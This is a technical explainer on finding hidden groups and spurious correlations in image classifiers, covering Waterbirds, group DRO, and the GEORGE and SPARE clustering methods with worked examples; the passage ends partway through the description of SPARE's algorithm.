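# Finding hidden groups by clustering a model's embeddings, and what happens when the spurious attribute is entangled

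## What problem does clustering a model's embeddings try to solve?

Clustering a model's embeddings is a way to find the kinds of examples a classifier fails on when nobody has labelled those kinds. An embedding is the vector that a neural network computes for an input, usually at its last layer before the output. Clustering groups vectors that lie close together, in the hope that some groups will be kinds of input that the classifier handles badly.

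Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the usual test case, the Waterbirds dataset, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land behind them, so only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) was right on 97.3% of test images on average, but on only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

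The 97.3% average is higher than a plain average over the test images would be. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, but Sagawa and colleagues weight the four combinations of bird and background by their shares of the training set.

### Classes, groups and worst-group accuracy

The *classes* are the answers the model must choose between, here waterbird and landbird. A *core feature*, here the bird's shape and plumage, is a property of the input that determines the class both in training and at test time. A *spurious attribute*, such as the background, correlates with the class in the training data but does not reliably indicate it elsewhere. Other differences within a class, such as pose or lighting, are *nuisance variation*.

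A *group* consists of the examples that share one class and one value of the spurious attribute, which gives Waterbirds four groups. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are the *majority groups*, where the spurious correlation holds. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the *minority groups*. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy of a classifier f on the group where it does worst:

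$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(f) = \min_{g}\; \Pr\big(f(x) = y \mid (x, y) \text{ belongs to group } g\big)$$

where x is the input and y its class. A model that scored 99%, 98%, 75% and 60% on the four groups would have a worst-group accuracy of 60%, however few images the last group held. The vocabulary varies between papers: Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, write "subclass" for group and "robust accuracy" for worst-group accuracy.

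Two other datasets come up often. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, since men make up only about 6% of the blond faces. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues got 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), contains handwritten digits tinted red or green. The task is to tell whether the digit is below 5, but the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The colour agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images, and an ordinarily trained network got 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test.

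All of these correlations except CelebA's are artificial, but medical imaging suggests that the problem also arises in practice. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) examines a classifier that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest x-rays. Most of the x-rays in its data that show a pneumothorax also show a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. Patients with a drain are already being treated, so the cases that matter most to a doctor are those without one. The classifier did far worse on those cases than its overall score would suggest.

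### Training for the average, and training for the worst group

Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimization*, or ERM. It looks for the network weights that minimise the average loss over the training set, the loss being a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. If group g has n_g of the n training examples, and L_g is the average loss on that group, one can regroup the sum:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) \;=\; \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g$$

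Each group counts toward the total in proportion to its size. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 56/4,795, or about 1.2%, so even a large improvement on them barely changes the total. A classifier that used only the background would be right on about 95% of the training images and wrong on every image in both minority groups.

Sagawa and colleagues observed this trade on the Waterbirds dataset. When they penalized large weights so strongly that the network could no longer fit every training image, ERM kept 97.6% average accuracy on the training set, but worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% on test images. The trade is only part of the explanation, though. Without the strong penalty, the network fit all the training images, including all 56 waterbirds on land, and so sacrificed no group's training accuracy, yet its worst-group test accuracy was still only 60.0%. In that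 case the problem is generalization, because what the network learned in order to fit a few dozen atypical images did not carry over to new ones.

*Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, changes the objective. It replaces the weighted sum with a maximum:

$$\min_{f}\; \max_{g}\; L_g$$

In Sagawa and colleagues' version, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each training step by the weight of the example's group, so a group's size no longer determines how much it counts.

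Group DRO does little for a network that can fit all its training data, because when the average training loss is near zero, so is the loss on every group. On CelebA with standard settings, it scored the same 41.1% on the worst group as ERM. It helps much more with stronger regularization (penalties or early stopping that keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly). When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% with ERM to 91.4% with group DRO on Waterbirds, and from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.0% to 93.5%, which seems a small loss compared with the worst-group gain.

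These benchmarks are still used, but the figures for a given method vary considerably between papers, so it is safer to compare methods within one paper than across two. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 69.1% for ERM and only 78.6% for group DRO.

However, group DRO needs a group label for every training example, though not at test time. Waterbirds has these labels because the people who made the images chose the background for each bird. A hospital has no such record for chest drains. Somebody would first have to suspect that the drains matter and then go through the archive marking them, and nobody can label an attribute they haven't thought of. According to Sohoni and colleagues, the main obstacle to using robust training in practice is that the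 groups are often unlabelled and sometimes haven't been identified at all.

### Clusters in place of group labels

Approximate group labels may be good enough. In a supplementary experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues withheld gender from group DRO and supplied a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, along with four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses. The five attributes and the class label made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four true groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using gender itself and 37.8% for ERM. This is only one experiment, and people annotated the proxy, so it does not show that a computer's guess at the groups would be good enough, but it makes the attempt reasonable.

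The approach has two steps. The first is to train a classifier in the ordinary way, compute the embedding of every training example, and cluster the embeddings of each class separately. The second is to train another classifier with group DRO, or another robust method, treating the clusters as if they were the groups. GEORGE, a method by Sohoni and colleagues, works this way. A later method, SPARE, instead clusters the model's outputs early in training.

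Researchers cluster within each class partly because the class labels are already available and every group lies inside one class by definition. The geometry of the embedding is another reason. Park and colleagues describe this geometry using the average embedding of each group. The distance between the averages for waterbirds on water and landbirds on water reflects the core feature, while the distance between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land reflects the spurious attribute. Training a classifier pushes the classes apart, so clustering the whole dataset is likely to return the classes, which are already known. Within a single class that difference is gone, so the background has a better chance of being the largest remaining difference.

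Clustering all the images together would not help, even if the clusters matched the backgrounds perfectly. The dataset has about 1,100 waterbirds, of which 56 (5%) are on land, and roughly 3,700 landbirds, of which about 3,500 are on land. A perfect "land" cluster would therefore hold about 3,500 landbirds and 56 waterbirds. The landbirds would almost entirely determine its average loss, so group DRO would not give it extra weight. The same split among the waterbirds alone would put exactly those 56 images in their own cluster.

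### The clustering tools

The simplest clustering method is *k-means*. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts with k initial centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the centres stop moving. This makes the squared distances from points to their centres small, but the result depends on the initial centres, so people often run it several times. According to *Clustering*, part of the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, k-means suits clusters of even size and works poorly on elongated or irregular ones. Both limits matter when looking for hidden groups. A minority group may be a twentieth of its class, and k-means can sometimes reduce the squared distances more by splitting a large group in half than by separating a small one.

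A *Gaussian mixture* is more flexible than k-means. It assumes that the points come from several bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, size and shape, so a cloud may be long and thin. Fitting alternates between calculating the probability that each point came from each cloud and finding the clouds that best fit the points given those probabilities. k-means is roughly the special case in which all the clouds are small, round and alike. The user must again choose the number of clouds, and the fitted mixture will use all of them. scikit-learn's *Gaussian mixture models* recommends choosing the number with held-out data or a statistical criterion.

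Another way to choose the number of clusters is the *silhouette score*, which needs no labels. For each point, let a be its mean distance to the other points in its own cluster and b its mean distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The formula in scikit-learn's *silhouette_score* is then

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

averaged over all points. A point with a = 2 and b = 5 scores 0.6. The best possible value is 1, values near 0 indicate overlapping clusters, and a negative value generally means that the point sits in the wrong cluster. One can cluster the data with several values of k and keep the one with the highest score. The score measures only how compact and how far apart the clusters are. Clusters of birds facing left and birds facing right could score very well.

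Checking whether a cluster corresponds to a group requires the true group labels, which in practice means using a benchmark. Suppose a class has 1,000 images of waterbirds, 50 of them on land, and one cluster contains 200 images, 45 of which show a waterbird on land. *Cluster precision* is the share of the cluster that belongs to the group, 45/200 or 22.5%. *Cluster recall* is the share of the group that falls in the cluster, 45/50 or 90%. Waterbirds on land are four and a half times as common in this cluster as in the whole class, but more than three-quarters of the cluster's images are from outside the group. Sohoni and colleagues report similar proportions for this group.

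### When do the clusters match the groups that matter?

The clusters are not guaranteed to match the hidden groups. A clustering algorithm returns whatever divisions stand out in the embedding, and among waterbirds the most prominent one might be the background, the difference between gulls and pelicans, or the lighting. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), a paper on subtle differences in how hospitals acquire their images, describes a deeper problem, which it calls a paradox: people search for such differences in the embeddings of deep networks, but training optimises those networks to be insensitive to variables irrelevant to the task. To the extent that training succeeds, a clustering method has less to find.

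A spurious attribute can affect a classifier's predictions only if it leaves some trace in what the network computes. But the attribute may be *entangled*, meaning that it is present in the embedding without forming clusters of its own. The second classifier then trains on groups that have little to do with the first one's mistakes. The questions are therefore under what conditions the clusters match the groups that matter, and how much mismatch robust training can tolerate.

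## How does GEORGE find groups in a trained model?

GEORGE is a good method for examining these questions because Sohoni and colleagues tested it on images and also proved that clustering works under stated assumptions. We can therefore compare those assumptions with what the method does in practice. They presented GEORGE in 2020 and revised the paper in 2022, changing some of the results.

### The algorithm

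GEORGE works as follows:

1. Train a network on the class labels with ERM.
2. Run every training image through the network and record its embedding.
3. Reduce each embedding to a few numbers. One option is UMAP, a standard technique that places points in a space of few dimensions so that near neighbours stay near each other. The other is to keep a single number, the *loss component*, which is the embedding's position along the direction perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary.
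4. Within each class, fit Gaussian mixtures with 2, 3 and so on up to 10 clusters, and keep the number of clusters with the highest silhouette score.
5. Split the clusters further, by a factor of five, to catch small ones that the previous step missed. Discard the new clusters that look spurious by a test based on the silhouette score.
6. Assign every training image to a cluster, and do the same for the validation images, using the clusters from the training set.
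7. Train a new network with group DRO, treating the clusters as groups. Of the versions of the network saved during training (the *checkpoints*), keep the one with the best accuracy on its worst validation cluster.

None of these steps uses a group label. A NeurIPS reviewer of Sohoni and colleagues' paper called the clustering "somewhat intricate" and said it was unclear how much GEORGE's performance depends on the details. Much of the intricacy is there because standard methods miss small clusters.

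### Why small clusters go missing

Sohoni and colleagues first tried k-means and ordinary Gaussian mixtures, but found that both often missed the smaller clusters, even well-separated ones.

For k-means, the cause lies in the quantity it optimises. He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, describes a "uniform effect", a tendency to produce clusters of similar size. With two clusters, making the squared distances from points to their centres as small as possible is equivalent to maximising

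$$N_1 N_2 \,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2$$

where N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the clusters and μ₁ and μ₂ are their centres. The product of the sizes is largest when they are equal. For 1,000 points it is 250,000 for an even split but only 47,500 for a split into 950 and 50, so the centres of the uneven clusters have to be much farther apart to compensate.

Suppose that 950 waterbirds on water form a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that 50 waterbirds on land form a similar cloud whose centre is 4 units away. The clouds barely overlap, and a person looking at a plot would see two clusters. Multiplying the cluster sizes by the squared distance between their centres gives the correct division a score of 950 × 50 × 4², or 760,000. Cutting the large cloud in half, with the small cloud whole on one side, gives clusters of 525 and 475 points whose centres are about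 1.9 units apart, for a score of about 901,000. The wrong division scores higher, so it is chosen, and the waterbirds on land make up less than a tenth of their cluster. The correct division would score higher if the small cloud were 5 units away, or if the two clouds were the same size.

A Gaussian mixture estimates the size of each cloud separately, so it doesn't have quite the same bias. But people often use k-means to choose a mixture's starting point, as He notes. A mixture can also fit a spare cloud to an irregularity in a large group instead of to a small group.

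Using more clusters than there are groups helps to recover the small groups. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) illustrates this with a two-dimensional dataset of one large group and two smaller ones. k-means with three clusters fails to recover the groups. With six, it finds both small groups and splits the large one into four pure clusters. Splitting a majority group should do little harm in GEORGE, because group DRO focuses on the cluster with the highest loss, and the pieces of an easy group will all have low loss.

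However, a cluster of only a dozen images may have very low accuracy just because it happens to contain several difficult ones. Sohoni and colleagues found that with too many clusters, some were spurious and made the estimate of worst-group accuracy too pessimistic and unstable, so GEORGE filters out the extra clusters.

### Clustering by the loss component

The loss component needs more explanation, because GEORGE used it alone on Waterbirds, without the fivefold splitting. Let v be an image's embedding and w the vector perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes. The loss component is

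$$s = \frac{w \cdot v}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

If y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and b is the classifier's constant offset, the usual loss on that image is

$$\ell = \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y(\lVert w \rVert s + b)}\big)$$

The loss depends on the embedding only through s, so two waterbirds with the same s have the same loss. Clustering one class by its loss component therefore groups the images by how well the first network classified them. This removes variation parallel to the boundary, such as differences in pose that don't affect the prediction, but it can also remove traces of the background. A waterbird on water that is hard to recognise for some other reason, such as being partly hidden, will be grouped with the waterbirds on land.

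This only works if the first network does noticeably worse on the minority groups *in the training set*. A network that fits every training image puts them all well onto the correct side of the boundary, with losses near zero, so the loss component contains little information about groups. Strong regularization prevents this. Sagawa and colleagues raised the coefficient of the penalty on large weights from the default of 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds, and ERM then classified only 20 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly. With early stopping, it classified only 4 correctly.

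A network regularized in this way relies on the features that work for most images, including the background, so it classifies rare groups less accurately than it would without the regularization. It places most waterbirds on water far on the waterbird side of the decision boundary, and most waterbirds on land near the boundary or across it. This spreads the examples out along the loss component, which makes it easier for a mixture model to separate the rare groups from the common ones.

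GEORGE's results on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence that land and water backgrounds form separate clusters in the full embedding. They show more directly that images which break the correlation have high loss.

### A mathematical model of hidden groups

Sohoni and colleagues' theory starts from a *generative model*, a description of how the data might arise. Each example has a list Z of k hidden attributes, each equal to −1 or +1. In Waterbirds, these would be the type of bird and the background. Each combination of values is a group. The attributes determine the distribution of a feature vector V, which is Gaussian within each group. An unknown function g turns the features into the input, X = g(V), for example by rendering them as an image. The class label Y depends on only some of the attributes. The researcher sees X and Y but not V or Z.

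If this model of the data is right, the examples of one class form several Gaussian clouds in feature space, one for each group. Clustering should then recover the groups, as long as one can get from the images back to the features. In *Addressing Hidden Stratification*, a blog post about the work, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) hope that a network powerful enough to do the classification task will approximately invert g, the function that maps features to images. If it doesn't, they write, one can't expect clustering to work well in general.

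Example 3.1 in the paper shows why a classifier fails on rare groups even when it has the right features. The example has two features, V₁ and V₂, and the second attribute determines the class. In each class, a rare group makes up a fraction α of the examples. The table gives the centre of each group and the scores that two linear classifiers assign to it. A positive score means the classifier predicts class +1.

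| Group | Centre (V₁, V₂) | Share of its class | V₁ + V₂ | −V₁ + 4V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class −1, majority | (−4, −4) | 1 − α | −8 | −12 |
| Class −1, rare | (4, −2) | α | 2 | −12 |
| Class +1, majority | (4, 4) | 1 − α | 8 | 12 |
| Class +1, rare | (−4, 2) | α | −2 | 12 |

The sign of V₂ matches the class at all four centres, so V₂ represents the core feature. The sign of V₁ matches the class only in the majority groups, so V₁ represents a spurious attribute, such as the background.

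When α is close to zero, the average loss depends almost entirely on the two majority groups. Regularization limits the length of the weight vector, so the loss on those groups is lowest when the weights point along the line between their centres, which gives the classifier V₁ + V₂. The majority centres are then 8/√2, or about 5.7 units, from the boundary, and the rare centres are about 1.4 units from it, on the wrong side.

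Group DRO leads to the score −V₁ + 4V₂. Dividing this by the length of the weight vector, √17, shows that every centre is about 2.9 units from the boundary, on the correct side. The majority groups lose about half their margin, which matters little because they started far from the boundary.

How rare does a group have to be before ERM gives up on it? One can calculate this by treating each cloud as a single point at its centre. If ρ is the greatest length that the weight vector may have, ERM's boundary passes exactly through the rare centres when

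$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = \frac{0.8}{1 + e^{12\rho/\sqrt{5}}}$$

and it misclassifies them when α is any smaller. With ρ = 1, the threshold is about 0.4% of the class. With ρ = 0.5, a tighter limit, it is about 5%. So the fate of a group depends on the strength of the regularization as well as on the group's size, which fits what Sagawa and colleagues observed on Waterbirds.

Sohoni and colleagues state the result for the limit as α approaches zero. ERM's worst-group accuracy is at most proportional to α, so it falls to zero, while group DRO's falls short of 100% by at most an amount proportional to α. These rates require the clouds to narrow as α shrinks. If the clouds kept a standard deviation of 1, V₁ + V₂ would still classify about 8% of each rare group correctly, and −V₁ + 4V₂ about 99.8%.

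Sohoni and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure, which comes from imbalance, from "inherent hardness". Some groups resemble the other class so closely that no classifier could do well on them, even if the groups were known. GEORGE can help only with the failures that come from imbalance.

### What Lemma 1 and Theorem 1 prove

The next step is to replace the true groups with estimated ones. If two clouds overlap, nobody can tell for certain which one produced a point in the overlap, even with unlimited data. Lemma 1 gets around this by estimating each group's *average loss* without deciding which examples belong to it. For a group c, it gives every example x in the same class the weight

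$$w(x, c) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{group } c)}{p(x \mid \text{class of } c)}$$

The numerator is how likely the example is within the group, and the denominator is how likely it is within the class. Averaging over the class multiplies each weighted loss by p(x | class), which cancels the denominator and leaves an average over the group. The weighted average of the losses over the class is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average loss on group c, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples.

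These weights are a form of *soft assignment*. By Bayes' rule, w is the probability that the example belongs to the group, divided by the group's share of the class. If waterbirds on land are 5% of waterbirds, an image with a 50% probability of being one gets a weight of 10, and an image with a 1% probability gets a weight of 0.2. A *hard assignment* would put each image entirely in its most probable cluster, which biases the estimated losses when the clusters overlap.

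Lemma 1 assumes that one knows the true distributions. Theorem 1 deals with having to estimate them. Suppose that each group has its own distinct Gaussian distribution, that the loss and the classifier are Lipschitz (a small change in the input causes only a proportionately small change in the output), and that the classifier's parameters are bounded. Suppose also that one estimates the mixture with a particular algorithm from the theoretical literature. Let R be the true worst-group loss, let f̂ be the classifier that minimises the estimated worst-group loss, and let f range over all the classifiers allowed. Then, with high probability,

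$$R(\hat f) - \min_f R(f) \;\le\; \tilde{O}\!\left(\sqrt{1/n}\right)$$

where the tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. Apart from those factors, four times as much data halves the bound on the excess loss. Group DRO with the true group labels improves at the same rate, so in this setting the lack of labels does not slow the rate of improvement.

This is a strong conclusion, but it rests on premises that practice mostly does not supply.

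**Distinct Gaussian groups.** Training doesn't force a network's groups to be Gaussian. Waterbirds on land might form one cluster for bamboo and another for broadleaf forest, or a curved shape that no single Gaussian fits. UMAP distorts these shapes further. If two groups have the same distribution in the feature space, no method can tell them apart using those features.

The theorem applies when one has the features V or can recover them from the images. GEORGE instead uses the embedding of a network trained only to predict the classes. How close this embedding comes to V depends partly on the network's architecture, and the loss component keeps only one direction of the embedding.

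The proof assumes that the number of groups is known, but GEORGE has to estimate it from silhouette scores and then deliberately adds more clusters.

Sohoni and colleagues describe a version of group DRO that accepts soft assignments, which give each example a probability of belonging to each group, but their experiments used hard clusters. The proof also uses separate samples to estimate the mixture and to train the classifier, whereas the experiments used all the training data for both.

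The theorem also gives only a rate of improvement, which is of little use for working out how much data one needs in the first place. A ResNet-50's embedding has 2,048 dimensions, so specifying the covariance of one Gaussian in that space takes about 2.1 million numbers, while Waterbirds has only 56 images of waterbirds on land. Reducing the embedding to a few dimensions makes the estimation feasible, but then the premise has to hold for the reduced vectors.

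Sohoni and colleagues concede that estimating the distribution this accurately is a strong requirement and hard to ensure in practice. The theorem is best read as showing that the two-step approach is coherent. Experiments are needed to test whether it works on real embeddings.

### Results on Waterbirds and undersampled MNIST

On Waterbirds, Sohoni and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 63.3% with ERM, 76.2% with GEORGE and 90.7% with group DRO using the true groups. GEORGE's improvement over ERM was a little under half of group DRO's. Overall accuracy fell from 97.3% with ERM to 95.7% with GEORGE and 92.7% with group DRO.

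The clusters behind this improvement were quite impure. In every run, GEORGE produced a cluster with a precision of at least 0.19 and a recall of at least 0.91 for waterbirds on land. At those minimums, the cluster would contain 51 of the 56 waterbirds on land and nearly 220 waterbirds on water. For landbirds on water, the minimums were 0.33 and 0.93. Each group makes up about 5% of its class, so its share of the cluster was roughly four to seven times its share of the class. One would expect clustering by loss to give high recall and low precision, because the cluster of poorly classified waterbirds includes nearly all the birds on land and also the difficult birds on water.

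The second dataset, undersampled MNIST, has handwritten digits that the network must classify as either below 5 or 5 and above. The groups are the ten digits. Sohoni and colleagues removed 95% of the 8s, leaving them as 1.2% of their class. Worst-group accuracy was 93.9% with ERM, 95.7% with GEORGE and 96.8% with group DRO using the true digits. GEORGE's gain of 1.8 points over ERM is small, and both figures have a margin of ±0.6, but even group DRO gained only 2.9 points.

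In 80% of runs, GEORGE found a cluster with a precision of at least 0.54 and a recall of at least 0.74 for the digit 8. Given how rare the 8s are, that is far purer than the Waterbirds clusters. In the 2020 version of the paper, every run produced a cluster with a precision of at least 0.81 and a recall of at least 0.80. Both versions report the same final accuracy, 95.7%, but their cluster figures differ enough that the exact values deserve some caution.

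Undersampled MNIST is also an easier test of clustering than a spurious attribute would be. An 8 is a different shape from a 5 or a 7, and the network needs to recognise shapes to do its task. No misleading attribute accompanies the classes, so the experiment shows only that GEORGE can find a rare kind of example. The clusters also reflected other differences. In 60% of runs GEORGE divided the 7s into two clusters by handwriting style, and Sohoni and colleagues report that 7s with a line through the middle often formed their own cluster. The digit labels did not include that distinction, and GEORGE could not determine whether it mattered.

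### Where the 22-point gain comes from

The 2020 version of the paper reported improving worst-group accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. The revised version reports up to 22, but the Waterbirds figures above differ by only 12.9. The 22-point figure comes from a different way of choosing the checkpoint.

Like the test set, the Waterbirds validation set splits each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds, and by default Sohoni and colleagues weight its images to match the training set's proportions. They also tried leaving the validation set unweighted, and, as a reference point, choosing the checkpoint by its true worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. Their results for worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds were:

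| How the checkpoint was chosen | ERM | GEORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted validation set, no group labels | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| Unweighted validation set, no group labels | 60.7% | 83.3% |
| True worst-group validation accuracy | 68.8% | 83.8% |

The first two rows use the ERM checkpoint with the best average accuracy and the GEORGE checkpoint with the best worst-cluster accuracy. The 22 points are the difference between 83.3% and 60.7%.

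The weighting matters so much for GEORGE because its clusters are impure. A cluster with a precision of 0.19 and a recall of 0.91 contains 91% of the waterbirds on land and about 20% of those on water. In the weighted validation set, its accuracy mostly reflects the birds on water. If the same percentages hold in the unweighted set, where half the waterbirds are on land, the cluster's precision rises to about 82%. Its accuracy is then close to the accuracy on all waterbirds on land, and choosing by it works almost as well as choosing with true labels (83.3% against 83.8%).

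The comparison using true labels, where the gain is 15.0 points, is probably the best measure of what training on the clusters contributes, because both methods then choose their checkpoint by the same standard. The rest of the 22-point gain depends on having a validation set in which the minority groups are common. Sohoni and colleagues rightly argue that training and validation sets with different distributions are realistic in many situations, but here the minority groups have to be more common in the validation set than in the training set. Someone who doesn't know what the groups are can't collect such a validation set on purpose.

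## Why cluster a model's outputs early in training?

GEORGE clusters after the first network has finished training, when only strong regularization keeps the minority groups' losses high. An alternative is to cluster before the network has had time to fit the minority groups' examples. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called SPARE ("separate early and resample"), which usually clusters the network's outputs after one or two epochs (passes through the training data).

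Clustering early relies on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. If the background is simpler than the bird, the output should depend mostly on the background for a period early in training.

### What the network learns first

Yang and colleagues model each input as a sum of three vectors:

$$x = v_c + v_s + \xi$$

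The core vector v_c is the same for every example of a class, and the spurious vector v_s is the same for every example with a given value of the spurious attribute. The noise ξ is random and covers everything else. All the core and spurious vectors are orthogonal to one another. A feature's *noise-to-signal ratio* is R = σ/‖v‖, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise along the feature's direction and ‖v‖ is the length of the feature's vector. For example, a background that looks nearly the same in every photograph has a low ratio.

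The classifier is a two-layer network that starts from random weights and learns labels of +1 and −1 by gradient descent on the squared error. The proof uses an earlier result by Hu and colleagues that such a network at first behaves almost exactly like a linear model. When a linear model starts near zero, its error on each example is roughly equal to the example's label, so each training step adds a small multiple of the average of label times input. Each class +1 example that contains a spurious vector adds that vector to the average, and each class −1 example that contains it subtracts it, so the vector's coefficient in the average is proportional to the difference between the two counts.

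Theorem 4.1 makes this precise. Early in training, the output that the spurious vector produces by itself is approximately

$$f(v_s) \approx \frac{2\eta\zeta^2 t}{d}\; c\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2\; \frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

where c is the label of one class (+1 or −1), c′ is the other class, and n_{c,s} is the number of examples in class c that contain v_s. The remaining symbols are the number of training steps t, the learning rate η, the input dimension d, the number of training examples n, and a constant ζ that depends on the network's activation function. So the contribution grows steadily with time, with the squared length of the vector, and with how unevenly the attribute falls between the classes. For the core vector, the formula has ‖v_c‖² in place of ‖v_s‖² and the class's share of the data, n_c/n, in place of the last fraction.

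The group sizes in Waterbirds give a feel for the formula. Suppose that all the vectors have the same length, and let waterbirds have the label +1. Leaving out the common factor and the noise, the outputs are:

| Group | Images | From the bird | From the background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0.23 | −0.72 | −0.49 |
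| Landbird on land | 3,498 | −0.77 | −0.72 | −1.49 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | −0.77 | 0.18 | −0.59 |

Within each class, the two groups are 0.90 apart. The bird contributes the same amount to every image in its class, so it doesn't affect this gap. The two minority groups are only 0.10 apart, which is another reason to cluster each class separately.

### When the groups separate

Corollary 4.2 applies this result to groups. If every majority group has at least K examples and every minority group has at most k, then for nearly all examples in a majority group, the spurious attribute moves the output toward the correct label by at least ‖v_s‖²(K − k)/n. For nearly all examples in a minority group whose attribute is typical of the other class, it moves the output away from the correct label by at least the same amount. (Both amounts omit the common factor, as in the table.) Noise spreads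 the outputs within each group, and the two groups separate if the gap between them is large compared with this spread.

The gap between clusters and the spread within them both grow in proportion to training time t, so training longer within this first phase does not sharpen the clusters much. Their sharpness depends on how large and how uneven the spurious feature is.

Clustering asks less of the network than looking for its mistakes does. *Just Train Twice*, a method by Liu and colleagues, takes the examples that a briefly trained network misclassifies and gives them extra weight. In the table, waterbirds on land have the wrong sign, but landbirds on water have the right one, so a search for errors would miss them entirely. Clustering would find the 0.90 gap in both classes. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive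 the condition for early misclassification in a similar linearized setting:

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

Here β^s and β^c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α is the majority groups' share of the data. When α is 95%, the spurious feature must be at least about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature, and when α is 75%, at least twice as strong. Separation in the output requires only that the gap exceed the noise.

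### The second phase, and the end of the window

The linear approximation holds for some time after the steady growth stops. Theorem 4.3 describes the point at which the linear model has converged, assuming balanced classes and very small minority groups. The core feature's contribution to the output is then at most about

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,R_s}{R_c}$$

where R_s and R_c are the noise-to-signal ratios of the spurious and core features. The labels are ±1, so with R_s = 0.1 and R_c = 0.5 the core feature accounts for at most 0.28.

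A linear model relies mostly on the spurious feature because that feature is less noisy. A model that reaches an output of 1 using a single feature also picks up noise with a standard deviation equal to that feature's R. If it takes a share p of its output from the core feature and the rest from the spurious one, the noise adds p²R_c² + (1 − p)²R_s² to the squared error. This is smallest at p = R_s²/(R_s² + R_c²), or about 4% in the example. Both features predict the class equally well on the majority groups, so favoring the noisier one has no benefit there.

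The two phases thus favour slightly different features. Length and correlation matter in the first phase, while consistency relative to length matters in the second. A vivid but highly variable background could therefore dominate at the start and have less influence later.

After this, the network starts to learn nonlinear functions, which it can use to fit the minority examples one by one. Clustering its outputs then no longer reveals the groups. The theorems give the lengths of the two phases only up to unspecified constants, so they support clustering early but can't be used to choose the epoch.

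Experiments also show real networks relying on the spurious attribute early in training. Yang and colleagues found that a partly trained network gave a similar output for the background of a Waterbirds image as for the whole image, but a very different output for the bird alone. Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and found that, for landbirds on land, its response to the background alone converged much faster than its response to the bird alone. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports the same order on Colored MNIST, where the network learns colour rapidly and the digit becomes dominant only later.

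The proofs depend on the linear approximation, but LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a similar result without it. Their inputs are lists of +1s and −1s. The class depends on whether the first two entries differ, which no linear model can compute, and the third entry usually matches the class. They prove that a two-layer network learns the third entry first, and exponentially fast. If the minority share is small enough (it has to shrink as the inputs get longer), accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. The *margins*, meaning output times label, become roughly equal and opposite for the two groups, which is close to ideal for clustering the output.

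With a larger minority share, their simulated networks eventually learned the true rule and classified both groups correctly. The difference in margins that SPARE needs can therefore be temporary even in this simple model. LaBonte and Muthukumar also find that the network can learn the two features at the same time, so it does not always learn only the spurious one early in training.

### The algorithm

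SPARE works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM for a small number of epochs.
2. Within each class, cluster the network's outputs with k-means, using the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters.
3. Give each example the weight w = 1/N, where N is the size of its cluster.
4. Train with minibatches in which the chance of drawing an example is proportional to w^λ.

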